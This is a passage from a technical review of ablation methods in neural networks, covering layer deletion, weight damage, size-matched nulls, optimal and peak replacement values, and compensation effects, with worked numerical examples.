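The direction tracks how predictable a text is to a language model, and formal human prose and much machine writing are both predictable. At the default threshold, the share of *New York Times* articles wrongly flagged as machine-written fell from 37.4% to 25.2%. This happened because the detector's scores shifted. Its ability to separate human from machine text barely changed on unfamiliar generators, where AUROC moved by at most 0.005. Zeroing feed-forward neurons is a different operation, so this result doesn't settle how the confounding neurons work. Computing the existing detector's AUROC with and without those neurons would settle it.

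## Damaging whole layers: DistilBERT, DeiT and Swin

Removing a whole layer is a far larger change than silencing 50 neurons, but many Transformers tolerate it. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) reports that trained vision Transformers stayed accurate when any single layer except the first was deleted, and concludes that these models contain a surprising amount of redundancy. Later tests complicate that conclusion, because some vision Transformers lose accuracy quickly, and in others the damage from ablating part of a layer may have little to do with what that part computes.

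### How residual connections make layers removable

Bhojanapalli and colleagues delete a layer by passing its input unchanged to the next one. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the input to later layers lacks only the deleted layer's contribution.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had found the same tolerance in convolutional image networks. They compared a residual network with VGG, an older design without residual connections. For two layers $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an input $y_0$, the two designs compute

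$$\text{residual: } y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) \qquad \text{plain: } y_2 = f_2\big(f_1(y_0)\big)$$

Deleting $f_1$ from the residual network leaves $y_0 + f_2(y_0)$, which resembles the original. Deleting it from the plain network gives $f_2$ a kind of input it never received in training. On CIFAR-10, deleting any layer of VGG reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting one of the residual network's 54 modules usually made no noticeable difference.

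Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. The input can go through each module or skip it, so $n$ modules give $2^n$ paths, and deleting one module removes half of them. Deleting ten of the 54 modules leaves $2^{44}$ paths, about a thousandth of the original number (the paper gives a millionth), but the error rate was still only about 20%.

This count can't be the whole explanation, since losing 99.9% of the paths did so little harm. The paths are also not independent, because $f_2$ is nonlinear and its output for $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ is not the sum of its outputs for $y_0$ and $f_1(y_0)$. A simpler account is that most modules change the running total only a little, so later modules can still use the total when one of these modules is removed.

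Some layers are indispensable despite residual connections. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that only the first layer of the decoder Pythia-6.9B was crucial. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that in the vision Transformer ViT-B, omitting the first attention block lowers accuracy far more than omitting any later one except the last.

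#### Why some models tolerate more than others

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed the layers whose output was most similar to their input and tested the models on ImageNet without retraining. Removing one of ViT-Base's 12 layers lowered its accuracy by 7 points, and removing four lowered it from 80.3% to 3.3%. DINOv2-Giant, which has 40 layers, kept 98.4% of its accuracy after losing ten.

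Depth explains only part of the difference. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but tolerates roughly twice as many removals. It was trained only on ImageNet, whereas ViT-Base was also trained on a dataset about ten times larger. This agrees with the 2021 study, in which models pre-trained on more data tolerated missing layers less well. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that such models may use more of their capacity.

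Models can also be trained to tolerate missing layers. In *ADMN* (2025), a vision Transformer with five layers removed scored 64.3% on ImageNet after ordinary fine-tuning, but 75.4% after fine-tuning that skipped layers at random. With all layers in place, random skipping lowered accuracy by just over one point.

Viespoli and Nanni also found that deleting ten whole layers from DINOv2 did less harm than deleting only ten attention blocks, which left 83.7% of its accuracy, or only ten feed-forward blocks, which left 89.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the similarity ranking may pick different layers in each case. One possible explanation is that the two blocks in a layer partly cancel each other. If the attention block adds 3 to a coordinate and the feed-forward block subtracts 3, the layer leaves the coordinate unchanged, but deleting either block shifts it by 3. The damage would then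 come from the shift rather than from any lost information.

### Pruning, signs and shuffling in DistilBERT

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, damaged weights instead of deleting layers. They used a DistilBERT model fine-tuned for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them by type. The model labels every token, so its output layer reads all positions, not just [CLS].

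Jankowski and colleagues worked on six weight matrices, one at a time: the position embeddings, two matrices in the first layer, two in the last layer, and the output layer. Without any retraining, they tried five kinds of damage:

- pruning a growing share of the smallest weights
- replacing every weight with its sign, +1 or −1
- shuffling the weights, either all together or separately among the positive and the negative ones
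- adding normally distributed noise
- flipping the signs of the smallest weights

Damage to the early matrices lowered the F1 score faster than damage to the late ones. When Jankowski and colleagues kept only the signs of an early matrix's weights and pruned it, the model's predictions became almost random. When they did the same to the deepest matrices, the model kept a high score even after heavy pruning. In the later layers, shuffling the positive weights among themselves and the negative weights among themselves had almost no effect. The model kept a reasonable score even when they shuffled all of a matrix's weights regardless of sign, which they attribute to the residual connections carrying information past the damaged matrix.

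They add that the fragility of early layers may be unsurprising, since damage near the input passes through every later layer and can grow. It does not always grow, however. When they pruned up to 40% of the position embeddings, the activations in later layers stayed close to their original pattern. At higher pruning rates, the activations of the first layer changed less than the damaged embeddings.

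Reducing weights to signs also changes their scale, which makes the layers hard to compare. Most weights in a BERT-type model are much smaller than 1, so replacing them with +1 and −1 makes the matrix's output many times larger. This hardly matters in the output layer, because multiplying all the logits by the same factor doesn't change which one is highest. In the first layer, the larger output can dominate the rest of the residual stream, so the test may exaggerate the difference in fragility between early and late layers. Shuffling avoids this because it keeps the same set of weights, and it gave the same order of fragility with a smaller difference.

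#### Flipped position embeddings

DistilBERT's score did not fall steadily as Jankowski and colleagues flipped more signs in its position embeddings, and the model performed better once they had flipped all of them. They believe residual connections and LayerNorm make the network insensitive to a global change of sign. In their account, each layer inverts the signal again, so the model's six layers, an even number, restore the original encoding by the end.

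This explanation is doubtful. The model adds the position vector to the word vector, so flipping the position vector alone doesn't invert the whole signal. A residual connection also passes its input on with the sign unchanged, so there is no reason for the signal to alternate from layer to layer.

The way attention uses positions suggests a simpler explanation. An attention score multiplies a vector from one position by a vector from another. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two position embeddings and $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices, the part of the score that depends only on position is, apart from scaling,

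$$p_i^\top M\, p_j = (-p_i)^\top M\, (-p_j).$$

Flipping only some of the signs scrambles this part of the score, but flipping all of them leaves it unchanged. The parts that combine a word with a position still change sign, so the model should recover only partially.

### Lost content or any disturbance of that size

An ablated component can seem important because later layers depend on its output, or because any change at that point disrupts them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, November 2026) presents a way to tell these two causes apart.

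They begin with mean ablation. At every token, they replace the output $x$ of an attention block with its average $\bar x$ over 256 reference images. This adds the following change to the residual stream:

$$\Delta = \bar x - x$$

They then run the model again with the block intact and add a scrambled version of $\Delta$, the *size-matched null*, which they build in two ways. The *shuffled null* permutes the channels of $\Delta$ (the coordinates of the hidden state). It uses the same permutation for every image and token, and the main results average over ten permutations. The *sign-flip null* leaves each value in its channel but reverses the sign of about half the values.

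Both versions enter the stream at the same place as the real change and differ from it only in direction. Their length is exactly the same because a sum of squares does not depend on order or sign. The block's own output stays in the stream, so later layers can still use it if they can tolerate the disturbance. The control set in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* matched the size only approximately.

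The *content effect* $C$ of a block is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, in percentage points. Over $N$ images,

$$C = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{1}_{\text{null}}(n) - \mathbf{1}_{\text{real}}(n)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(n)$ is 1 if the model classifies image $n$ correctly and 0 otherwise, averaged over permutations for the null. If $C$ is positive, ablating the block does more damage than an equally large disturbance in a scrambled direction.

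#### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has three channels and the rest of the network is linear. The correct class leads the runner-up by $2h_1 + h_2$, which comes to 2.5 points on a certain image. Channel 3 has no effect. Ablating a block adds $\Delta = (-2, 0, 1)$. These three numbers can go in six orders, all with the same length of about 2.24:

| Change to the stream | Change in the lead | New lead | Answer |
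|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0, 1), the real ablation | −4 | −1.5 | wrong |
| (−2, 1, 0) | −3 | −0.5 | wrong |
| (0, −2, 1) | −2 | 0.5 | right |
| (1, −2, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | right |
| (0, 1, −2) | +1 | 3.5 | right |
| (1, 0, −2) | +2 | 4.5 | right |

The model misclassifies this image under the real ablation but classifies it correctly under four of the six orders. The real change does the most damage because it falls on the channel that the classifier weights most heavily.

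Now take 1,000 images, of which the intact model classifies 800 correctly, and two invented blocks:

| | Block P | Block Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after real ablation | 750 | 700 |
| Correct under the null, on average | 790 | 698 |
| Damage from ablation | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Damage from the null | 1.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Content effect | +4.0 | −0.2 |

Ablating Q does the most damage. But any change as large as the ablation at Q's position lowers performance by about 10 points, so the damage is not evidence that later layers need Q's output. Ablating P does half as much damage, and four fifths of that damage disappears when the direction of the change is scrambled.

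Q's output could still matter, because the content effect compares only the number of images broken. The real ablation and the null might each break about 100 images, but different ones. Counting the images that fail under both would show how much the two sets overlap.

### Results for DeiT-Small, Swin-T and MambaVision

Kousar and Zia ran the test on five models, using all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. DeiT-Small is a vision Transformer with 12 layers that all work at the same resolution. Swin-T also has 12 attention blocks, but each attends only within small windows of the image, and the resolution falls in stages. The other three models are different sizes of MambaVision, a hybrid in which some layers use attention and others use Mamba, a *state-space* layer that reads the patches of an image in order while updating an internal state.

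Kousar and Zia use DeiT-Small and Swin-T as controls in their study of MambaVision. Because both controls are ordinary encoder classifiers, their results are more relevant than MambaVision's to the other models discussed here.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Average damage per block | Highest content effect | Lowest content effect | Blocks with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 79.9% | 2.10 | +4.22 | −8.75 | 7 of 12 |
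| Swin-T | 81.4% | 1.66 | +1.01 | −1.25 | 8 of 12 |
| MambaVision-T | 82.2% | 0.34 | +0.19 | −0.16 | 1 of 12 |
| MambaVision-S | 83.3% | 0.21 | +0.25 | −0.33 | 2 of 12 |
| MambaVision-B | 84.1% | 0.11 | +0.13 | −0.01 | 1 of 15 |

In the two Transformers, the direction of the change often matters. Ablating DeiT-Small's second attention block, for example, causes a drop of 9.7 points, compared with 5.4 for the null. In MambaVision, the null reproduces nearly all the damage. Averaged over the 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, the content effect is −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The interval lies well inside the ±0.10-point margin that Kousar and Zia fixed before the main runs.

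However, the average is a weak test because positive and negative effects cancel out. Swin-T's average is only +0.07 points, although eight of its blocks have significant effects.

MambaVision's effects are also small partly because its blocks do so little damage. A block whose ablation costs 0.1 points is unlikely to have a content effect of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore also compute a *content share*, which compares the typical content effect with the typical damage. With $d_b$ for the damage from ablating block $b$, and leaving out a correction for noise, it is

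$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_b C_b^2}{\sum_b d_b^2}}.$$

The content share is 0.20, 0.42 and 0.25 for the three sizes of MambaVision, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. On this measure, the hybrid MambaVision is much like Swin-T. Kousar and Zia conclude that MambaVision stands out because it tolerates the loss of any one block well, not because it lacks content effects.

#### When the null does more damage than the ablation

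DeiT-Small's high share needs a closer look. These are its results by block, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Attention block | Real ablation | Shuffled null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 10.1 | −8.7 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.4 | +4.2 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | +1.3 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.3 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.0 |

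At the first block, the shuffle null does seven times as much damage as the real ablation. Kousar and Zia point out that shuffling can move a large value into a channel that is normally small, which may be harsh in networks with outlier channels, such as BERT's coordinates 308 and 381. The sign-flip null avoids this, but they report it only for MambaVision.

The first block accounts for about three quarters of the squared content effects in DeiT-Small's share, which falls from 0.91 to about 0.46 without it. Ablating Swin-T's first block causes a 6.7-point drop, nearly all of which also occurs under the null. Excluding that block from the calculation raises Swin-T's share from 0.24 to about 0.43. The apparent contrast between the two Transformers therefore comes almost entirely from their first blocks.

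The small loss from ablating DeiT-Small's first block also seems to conflict with *First Attentions Last*, where omitting ViT-B's first attention block did a lot of damage. The two studies use different models and different replacement values. Kousar and Zia replace the block's output with its average, while *First Attentions Last* inserts nothing. If later layers depend on a constant that the first block supplies, as LLaMA2 depends on its massive activations, only omission would remove it.

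### What this means for ranking layers

Ranking layers by the damage their ablation causes, as researchers often do to identify the most important ones, mostly shows where the residual stream is sensitive. In MambaVision-T, the top-ranked block is an attention block. Ablating it causes a drop of 1.13 points, while its null causes a drop of 1.29 points. Across all 12 blocks, the rankings by real damage and by null damage have a correlation of 0.83.

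That sensitivity varies a lot. Two of the blocks each change the residual stream by about 19% of its length, but the change lowers accuracy by 0.58 points at one position and 0.08 points at the other.

In Swin-T, the block that does the most damage is not the one with the highest content effect. The first block does more than three times as much damage as any other, but its content effect is only 0.3 points. The fourth block has the highest content effect, 1.0 points, and does 1.9 points of damage. In DeiT-Small, blocks 2, 3 and 4 are the top three by both measures. A ranking by damage can therefore match the ranking by content effect, but checking whether it does requires comparison with a null.

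Kousar and Zia warn that using ablation damage to decide what to prune could remove the wrong components. This warning seems overstated for pruning without retraining. Someone who wants to delete a block with the least damage needs to know how much damage the deletion does, whatever the reason. The null matters for claims about what a block computes, and perhaps for pruning followed by retraining, which could make a sensitive position less sensitive.

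One permutation isn't enough for a reliable null. The content effect of Swin-T's first block was +1.65 points with one permutation but +0.32 with ten. Three blocks of MambaVision-B looked content-specific with one permutation, but none remained significant with ten.

The same method could provide the size-matched control missing from the experiments on BERT's outlier coordinates. A shuffled null would subtract the outlier's activation from an ordinary coordinate, and a sign-flip null would double the outlier's activation. The result for DeiT-Small's first block suggests that the shuffled null could be too harsh by itself, so both would be worth running.

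#### Accuracy, rank and confidence

The choice of score also affects the result. When the score is the log-probability of the correct class, almost every block of MambaVision-T differs from its null, sometimes in the opposite direction to accuracy. For example, ablating the last attention block lowers accuracy more than the null does but lowers the log-probability less.

To explain this, Kousar and Zia look at the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 logits, which stays the same if the logits all grow or shrink together. Real and null damage are nearly equal by this measure. They conclude that the differences in log-probability reflect confidence rather than evidence about the class.

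Rank is too coarse to establish that. The intact model already ranks the correct class first on 82% of the images. If ablation cuts that class's logit lead over the runner-up from 5 to 1, the evidence for it has weakened, but its rank stays the same. The change in this lead, relative to the overall spread of the logits, would be a more sensitive measure.

### Removing all blocks of one type

Testing one block at a time can also miss what several blocks contribute together. Kousar and Zia ablated all the attention blocks of each MambaVision model at once, and then all the Mamba blocks. The loss was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from ablating the same blocks one at a time. The table gives losses in percentage points.

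| Blocks ablated | Sum of single losses | Loss when ablated together | Ratio | Loss under a matched null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, 6 Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.7 | 1.80 |
| MambaVision-T, 6 attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.0 | 7.81 |
| MambaVision-S, 7 Mamba | 0.78 | 3.14 | 4.0 | 1.54 |
| MambaVision-S, 5 attention | 1.79 | 9.32 | 5.2 | 3.82 |
| MambaVision-B, 8 Mamba | 0.51 | 2.42 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
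| MambaVision-B, 7 attention | 1.08 | 9.10 | 8.4 | 1.10 |

When the six attention blocks of MambaVision-T are ablated one at a time, the separate accuracy drops add up to about 3 points, but ablating all six together lowers accuracy by more than 20 points.

The null for a group of blocks must match both the size of each change and how the changes combine. If two blocks each move the stream by 1 in the same direction, together they move it by 2. Permuting each block's change separately would make the two changes point in unrelated directions, so together they would move the stream by only about 1.4. Kousar and Zia used one shared permutation for all the blocks in a stage, which preserves the alignment between their changes. For the attention blocks of MambaVision-T, this raised the damage under the null from 4.2 to 7.8 points, still far less than the damage from the real ablation.

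Comparing an ablation with the removal of random layers can mislead if only the number of layers is matched. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that removing all layers of one type from a small hybrid language model did less damage on average than removing the same number of random layers. Some of the random draws included critical early layers.

Kousar and Zia attribute the extra damage in MambaVision to compensation, meaning that the remaining blocks of the same type make up for a single missing one. But the extra damage can also arise without compensation. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points and each of six blocks adds 1 point to that lead. Ablating any single block leaves a lead of 4 and causes no error, but ablating all six leaves −1 and causes an error. The accuracy losses from the single ablations add up to zero because accuracy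 changes only when the lead is gone.

The shared null doesn't rule this out. Each real ablation may remove evidence for the correct class, while a scrambled change is as likely to help that class as to hurt it. Measuring the lead would separate the two explanations. If the six single reductions in the lead add up to the joint reduction, the blocks are only accumulating evidence. If the joint reduction is larger, they may be compensating.

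Pairs of blocks show much less of the effect. Of the 66 possible pairs in MambaVision-T, nine did significantly more damage when ablated together than separately, and all nine were pairs of the same type. For three of the four strongest pairs, damage compounded almost as much under the aligned null as under the real ablation. The exception was a pair of neighbouring attention blocks, whose joint loss was 2.2 points more than the sum of their single losses, compared with 1.3 points more under the null.

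### How far the results generalise

The evidence comes from one hybrid family and two Transformers, with one trained checkpoint per model and one dataset. Effects this small could differ between training runs, as the positions of outlier coordinates do. Kousar and Zia ablated only attention and Mamba blocks, not feed-forward blocks. They report group ablations only for MambaVision, so it is unknown whether the effects of ablating several attention blocks compound in the same way in DeiT-Small or Swin-T.

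MambaVision's design makes it impossible to tell why some positions are more sensitive. In every stage, the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks, so any difference between the two types could be due to depth. The damage from single blocks is also small, which makes the measurements noisier. In MambaVision-B, sampling noise alone would produce a content share of about 0.32, more than the 0.25 that Kousar and Zia measured.

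The choice of reference images for the averages also affects the results. When Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision-T on larger images, the average content effect was +0.23 points with averages recomputed at the new size, but almost zero with the old averages. A poorly matched average adds an unusual value to both the real change and the null, which can hide the difference between them.

Adding noise to the images changed the results again. On 10,000 noisy photographs, ablating the first Mamba block of MambaVision-T did 4.1 points more damage than its null, compared with 0.1 points more on clean images. At the block that ranked first on clean images, the null now did 4.0 points more damage than the real ablation. Kousar and Zia still used averages from clean images in this test, so part of the change may come from the mismatch between those averages and the noisy images.

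## Replacement values and compensation by other components

The outdated averages in MambaVision changed the results because the damage from an ablation depends on the value that replaces the activation. The dependence is easiest to see in a neuron that carries no information. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive when the gap between its two logits is above zero, and the gap is

$$h_1 + h_2 - 5.$$

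Neuron 1 is 2 on positive reviews and −2 on negative ones. Neuron 2 stays within 0.1 of 5 on every review, so it works like a bias term, and the −5 in the output layer cancels it. The gap is therefore about 2 on positive reviews and −2 on negative ones. Setting neuron 2 to zero moves these gaps to about −3 and −7. The classifier then classifies every review as negative, and its accuracy on a balanced test set falls from 100% to 50%. Setting neuron 2 to its average of 5 instead leaves every prediction unchanged.

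The classifier depends on neuron 2 having a value between 3 and 7, but not on any information the neuron could carry about the review. LLaMA2's massive activations behave in the same way.

Mean ablation can fail too. Take two more invented neurons, in classifiers that otherwise get every review right:

- A *two-cluster* neuron is 3 on half the reviews and −3 on the other half, regardless of class. A later layer subtracts $4\max(0, 2-|h|)$ from a gap of 2 or −2. This term is zero for every value the neuron normally takes. At the average, which is 0, the term is 8, and every review comes out negative.
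- A *duplicate* neuron adds 2 to the gap on positive reviews and −2 on negative ones, while another neuron adds 1 or −1 in the same way. With the first neuron at its average of 0, the gap is still 1 or −1, so all the answers stay right. Resample ablation takes the value from a random review. Half the time that review belongs to the other class, and a positive review's gap becomes 1 − 2 = −1.

These are the accuracies after each replacement:

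| Neuron | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always near 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two clusters | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that researchers search for the best constant. They want to know how well the model could have done without the component, and they argue that a badly chosen replacement answers a different question. Write $M(X)$ for the intact model's output on input $X$, $M(X,a)$ for its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for a loss that measures how far apart the two are. The optimal constant for a dataset $D$ is

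$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big).$$

An ablation is called *total* if the replacement is independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total, but adding noise is not, because the noisy activation still depends on the input.

No total ablation can have a lower loss than replacing the component with the optimal constant $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss with the component fixed at $a$, so $a^*$ is the value that minimizes $g$. Zero ablation has loss $g(0)$ and mean ablation has $g$ at the mean, and neither can be lower than $g(a^*)$. Resample ablation draws $a$ at random, so its loss is an average of $g$ over many values, which also cannot be lower than $g(a^*)$.

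Every total ablation removes all the component's information about the input, so any loss above $g(a^*)$ must come from the replacement value. Li and Janson call this extra damage *spoofing* and describe two forms. The replacement can make the model treat one input like another, as resampling does with the duplicate neuron. It can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training, as mean ablation does with the two-cluster neuron.

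Comparing the replacement with the neuron's recorded range catches only some of these abnormal states. If neuron 2 has a standard deviation of 0.05, a replacement value of zero is easy to spot because it is 100 standard deviations from the neuron's average. But a value can be normal for its neuron and still be inconsistent with the network's other activations. For example, if a neuron marks questions, setting it to its usual value for questions while the model processes a statement creates a combination of activations that the later layers may never have received before.

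Li and Janson measured the size of the problem in GPT-2 Small, a decoder. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block by several methods, including *matched-prompt* ablation, which replaces the activation with one from the same sentence with different names.

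| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one's, median component | Rank correlation with matched-prompt ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for 89% of the loss under zero ablation, 82% under resampling and 67% under mean ablation. The last column shows that the choice of replacement also changes which components look important. Li and Janson consider matched prompts the best of the earlier measures, but someone has to design the pairs for each task, and many tasks have no natural pairing. Matched-prompt ablation isn't total either, because the second sentence shares most of its words with the first.

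#### Limits of the best constant

The proof applies to the true minimum, but Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. Their constants should therefore do at least as well as the mean on the data used to fit them, though they may not be the best possible.

Fitting constants is also close to retraining when an experiment ablates many neurons. Fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the next layer's biases, as in the worked example with three neurons, so choosing 4,000 constants to minimise the loss is a restricted way of tuning those biases. The result measures how well the model could perform after that tuning, which is an easier test than switching the neurons off.

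For classifiers, the choice of $D$ also matters. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much the duplicate neuron matters for positive reviews, and fits the constant on positive reviews only. The best constant is 2, which reproduces the intact model's output exactly, so the neuron appears useless because the constant already encodes the class. Mean ablation has the same problem, since the average over positive reviews is also 2. A test of damage to one class therefore needs constants computed over all the classes.

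### Peak ablation in vision and language models

Pochinkov and colleagues looked for a replacement value that takes less computation to find and needs no optimisation. They hypothesise that most neurons have a resting value, which they leave when the input contains something they respond to. *Peak ablation* replaces a neuron's activation with this resting value. To find it, they sort the neuron's recorded activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest one. For example, a neuron that is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1 and a peak of 0.

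Peak ablation would be harmless for the near-5 neuron and the two-cluster neuron. It would fail for the duplicate neuron because that neuron's most common value belongs to one of the two classes, so it would supply evidence for the wrong class on half the reviews.

Neurons inside the attention heads of four models were ablated, using three random selections per model. The table gives accuracies with half of the neurons in the heads ablated. ViT-Base classifies ImageNet pictures, RoBERTa-large fills in masked words, and Mistral 7B, a decoder, predicts the next word.

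| | ViT-Base | RoBERTa-large | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80.3% | 73.0% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 48.7% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.7% | 48.7% | 48.0% |
| Resample (mildest version tried) | 39.3% | 24.8% | 27.0% |

In the vision model, peak, mean and zero ablation are indistinguishable, since their results vary by 2.5 to 5.4 points between selections. With 90% of the neurons ablated, accuracy is at most 0.5% under every method. Peak ablation has a small lead in the language models at 50%, but in RoBERTa-large it falls behind at 90%, where it leaves an accuracy of 6.4% compared with 11.2% for zero ablation. (The accompanying text names resampling from random tokens as the best method at that level for both accuracy and loss. According to the results table, it has the lowest loss, but its accuracy is only 7.6%.)

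Zero, mean and peak ablation give similar results because most of these neurons have roughly symmetric activations centred on zero, so the three methods insert nearly the same value. Pochinkov and colleagues found exceptions in RoBERTa, including a neuron with two peaks, neither at zero. The similar results therefore don't show that zero ablation is safe for other kinds of neurons, such as BERT's outlier coordinates, which are far from zero on most tokens.

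Resampling looks much worse here partly because the values came from artificial inputs, such as random pixels for the vision model. Half the neurons then had activations from one input and half from another. Taking values from real photographs would show how much of the extra nine-point drop in ViT-Base comes from using random pixels.

### Experiments repeated with other replacements

Two 2026 studies of decoders reran their own experiments with different replacement values. In both, the main conclusion held, but the size of the effects changed.

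Li and Subramani found that zeroing a task's own feed-forward neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 points more than zeroing other tasks' neurons did. When they instead set each neuron to its average over altered prompts with a different correct answer, this gap grew to 36.1 points. With a second method of selecting neurons, it grew from 26.8 to 30.7 points. For whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the gap stayed close to zero, rising from 0.7 to 1.6 points, so sets of these large components still weren't specific to a task.

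The comparison between models was less stable. Under zero ablation, the gap ranged from 19.9 points in Llama-3.2-3B to 43.5 in Qwen3-4B, with the other three models spread between them. Under mean ablation, the gap stayed at about 44 in Qwen3-4B but was between 32 and 36 in the other four. Much of the difference among those four models therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* whether models use separate neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they disabled the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most and tested the model on the other tasks. Their main method replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a nearly identical problem that has a different answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, they compared this with mean and zero ablation.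 The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points on tasks of the same kind, with the loss on tasks of other kinds in brackets.

| Kind of task | Value from the altered problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

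All twelve comparisons show more damage to tasks of the same kind, which still supports separate groups of neurons, but the size of the damage depends on the replacement values. Values from the altered problem do between two and eight times as much harm as the other replacements because, as Han and colleagues point out, they push the model towards the wrong answer. The order of the tasks also changes, since the damage is greatest for formal reasoning under the main method and mean ablation, but greatest for language under zero ablation. The 33-point loss on formal reasoning therefore shows how strongly these neurons can mislead the model, which loses only about 6 to 8 points when their information is removed.

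### Components that seem to take over

Even with a good replacement value, ablating a component changes the inputs to the remaining components, so their outputs change too. If those changes partly restore the answer, an effect called compensation or self-repair, the drop in performance understates the ablated component's contribution.

On the earlier account, other components adjust when one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* described later layers compensating for an ablated one in a language model. When researchers removed the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name in sentences about Mary and John, "backup" heads became active. The most systematic study, by Rushing and Nanda, traced part of the effect to normalization and part to late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single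 mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offered a simpler explanation, in which the opposing components are active all along and ablation only removes the signal they oppose. Suppose one component adds 4 points to the right answer's lead, and a later component reads that signal and subtracts 1, leaving a net lead of 3. Removing the signal removes both effects, so the lead falls by 3. A researcher who expected it to fall by 4, the first component's direct contribution, would see one point of repair, although the later component has only stopped subtracting. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a *counterweight*, and one that reinforces the signal a *relay*.

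#### The dose scale

A single ablation is not enough to distinguish the two accounts. A backup component should stay at its resting level until most of the signal is gone, while a component that always counteracts the signal should respond in proportion from the start. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps.

They asked four instruction-tuned decoders whether short factual statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single feed-forward neuron in layer 18, number 11065, turned out to carry about half of the answer. Let $a(x)$ be such a neuron's activation on one statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = \tfrac12\big(a(x)+a(x')\big)$ and the contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, replacing the activation with $v$ amounts to a *dose* of

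$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$, its value is halfway between its values for the two statements and favours neither answer. At $\lambda = -1$, it has its value for the partner statement.

If a neuron is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the midpoint is 2. For the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which goes well past the value for the opposite answer. For the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which doubles the evidence for the correct answer. Zeroing this neuron would therefore damage only the classification of true statements, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the neuron is specific to that class.

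Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average but not for every pair. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 2.1 and a pair has the values 2.6 and 2.4, the dose for the true statement is 2(2.5 − 2.1)/(−0.2) = −4. For a neuron that is always near 5, $\Delta$ is almost zero and dividing by it makes the dose unstable, so the dose scale suits only components that respond differently to the two classes.

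The scale also helps explain the results of Han and colleagues. Their altered problems give a dose of −1, while mean ablation should give a dose near 0 if the averages lie close to the midpoints. The altered problems then produce a change about twice as large as mean ablation does, but they can reduce accuracy by much more than twice as much, because the model's answer changes only once it has lost its lead over the alternatives.

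#### One pair of neurons

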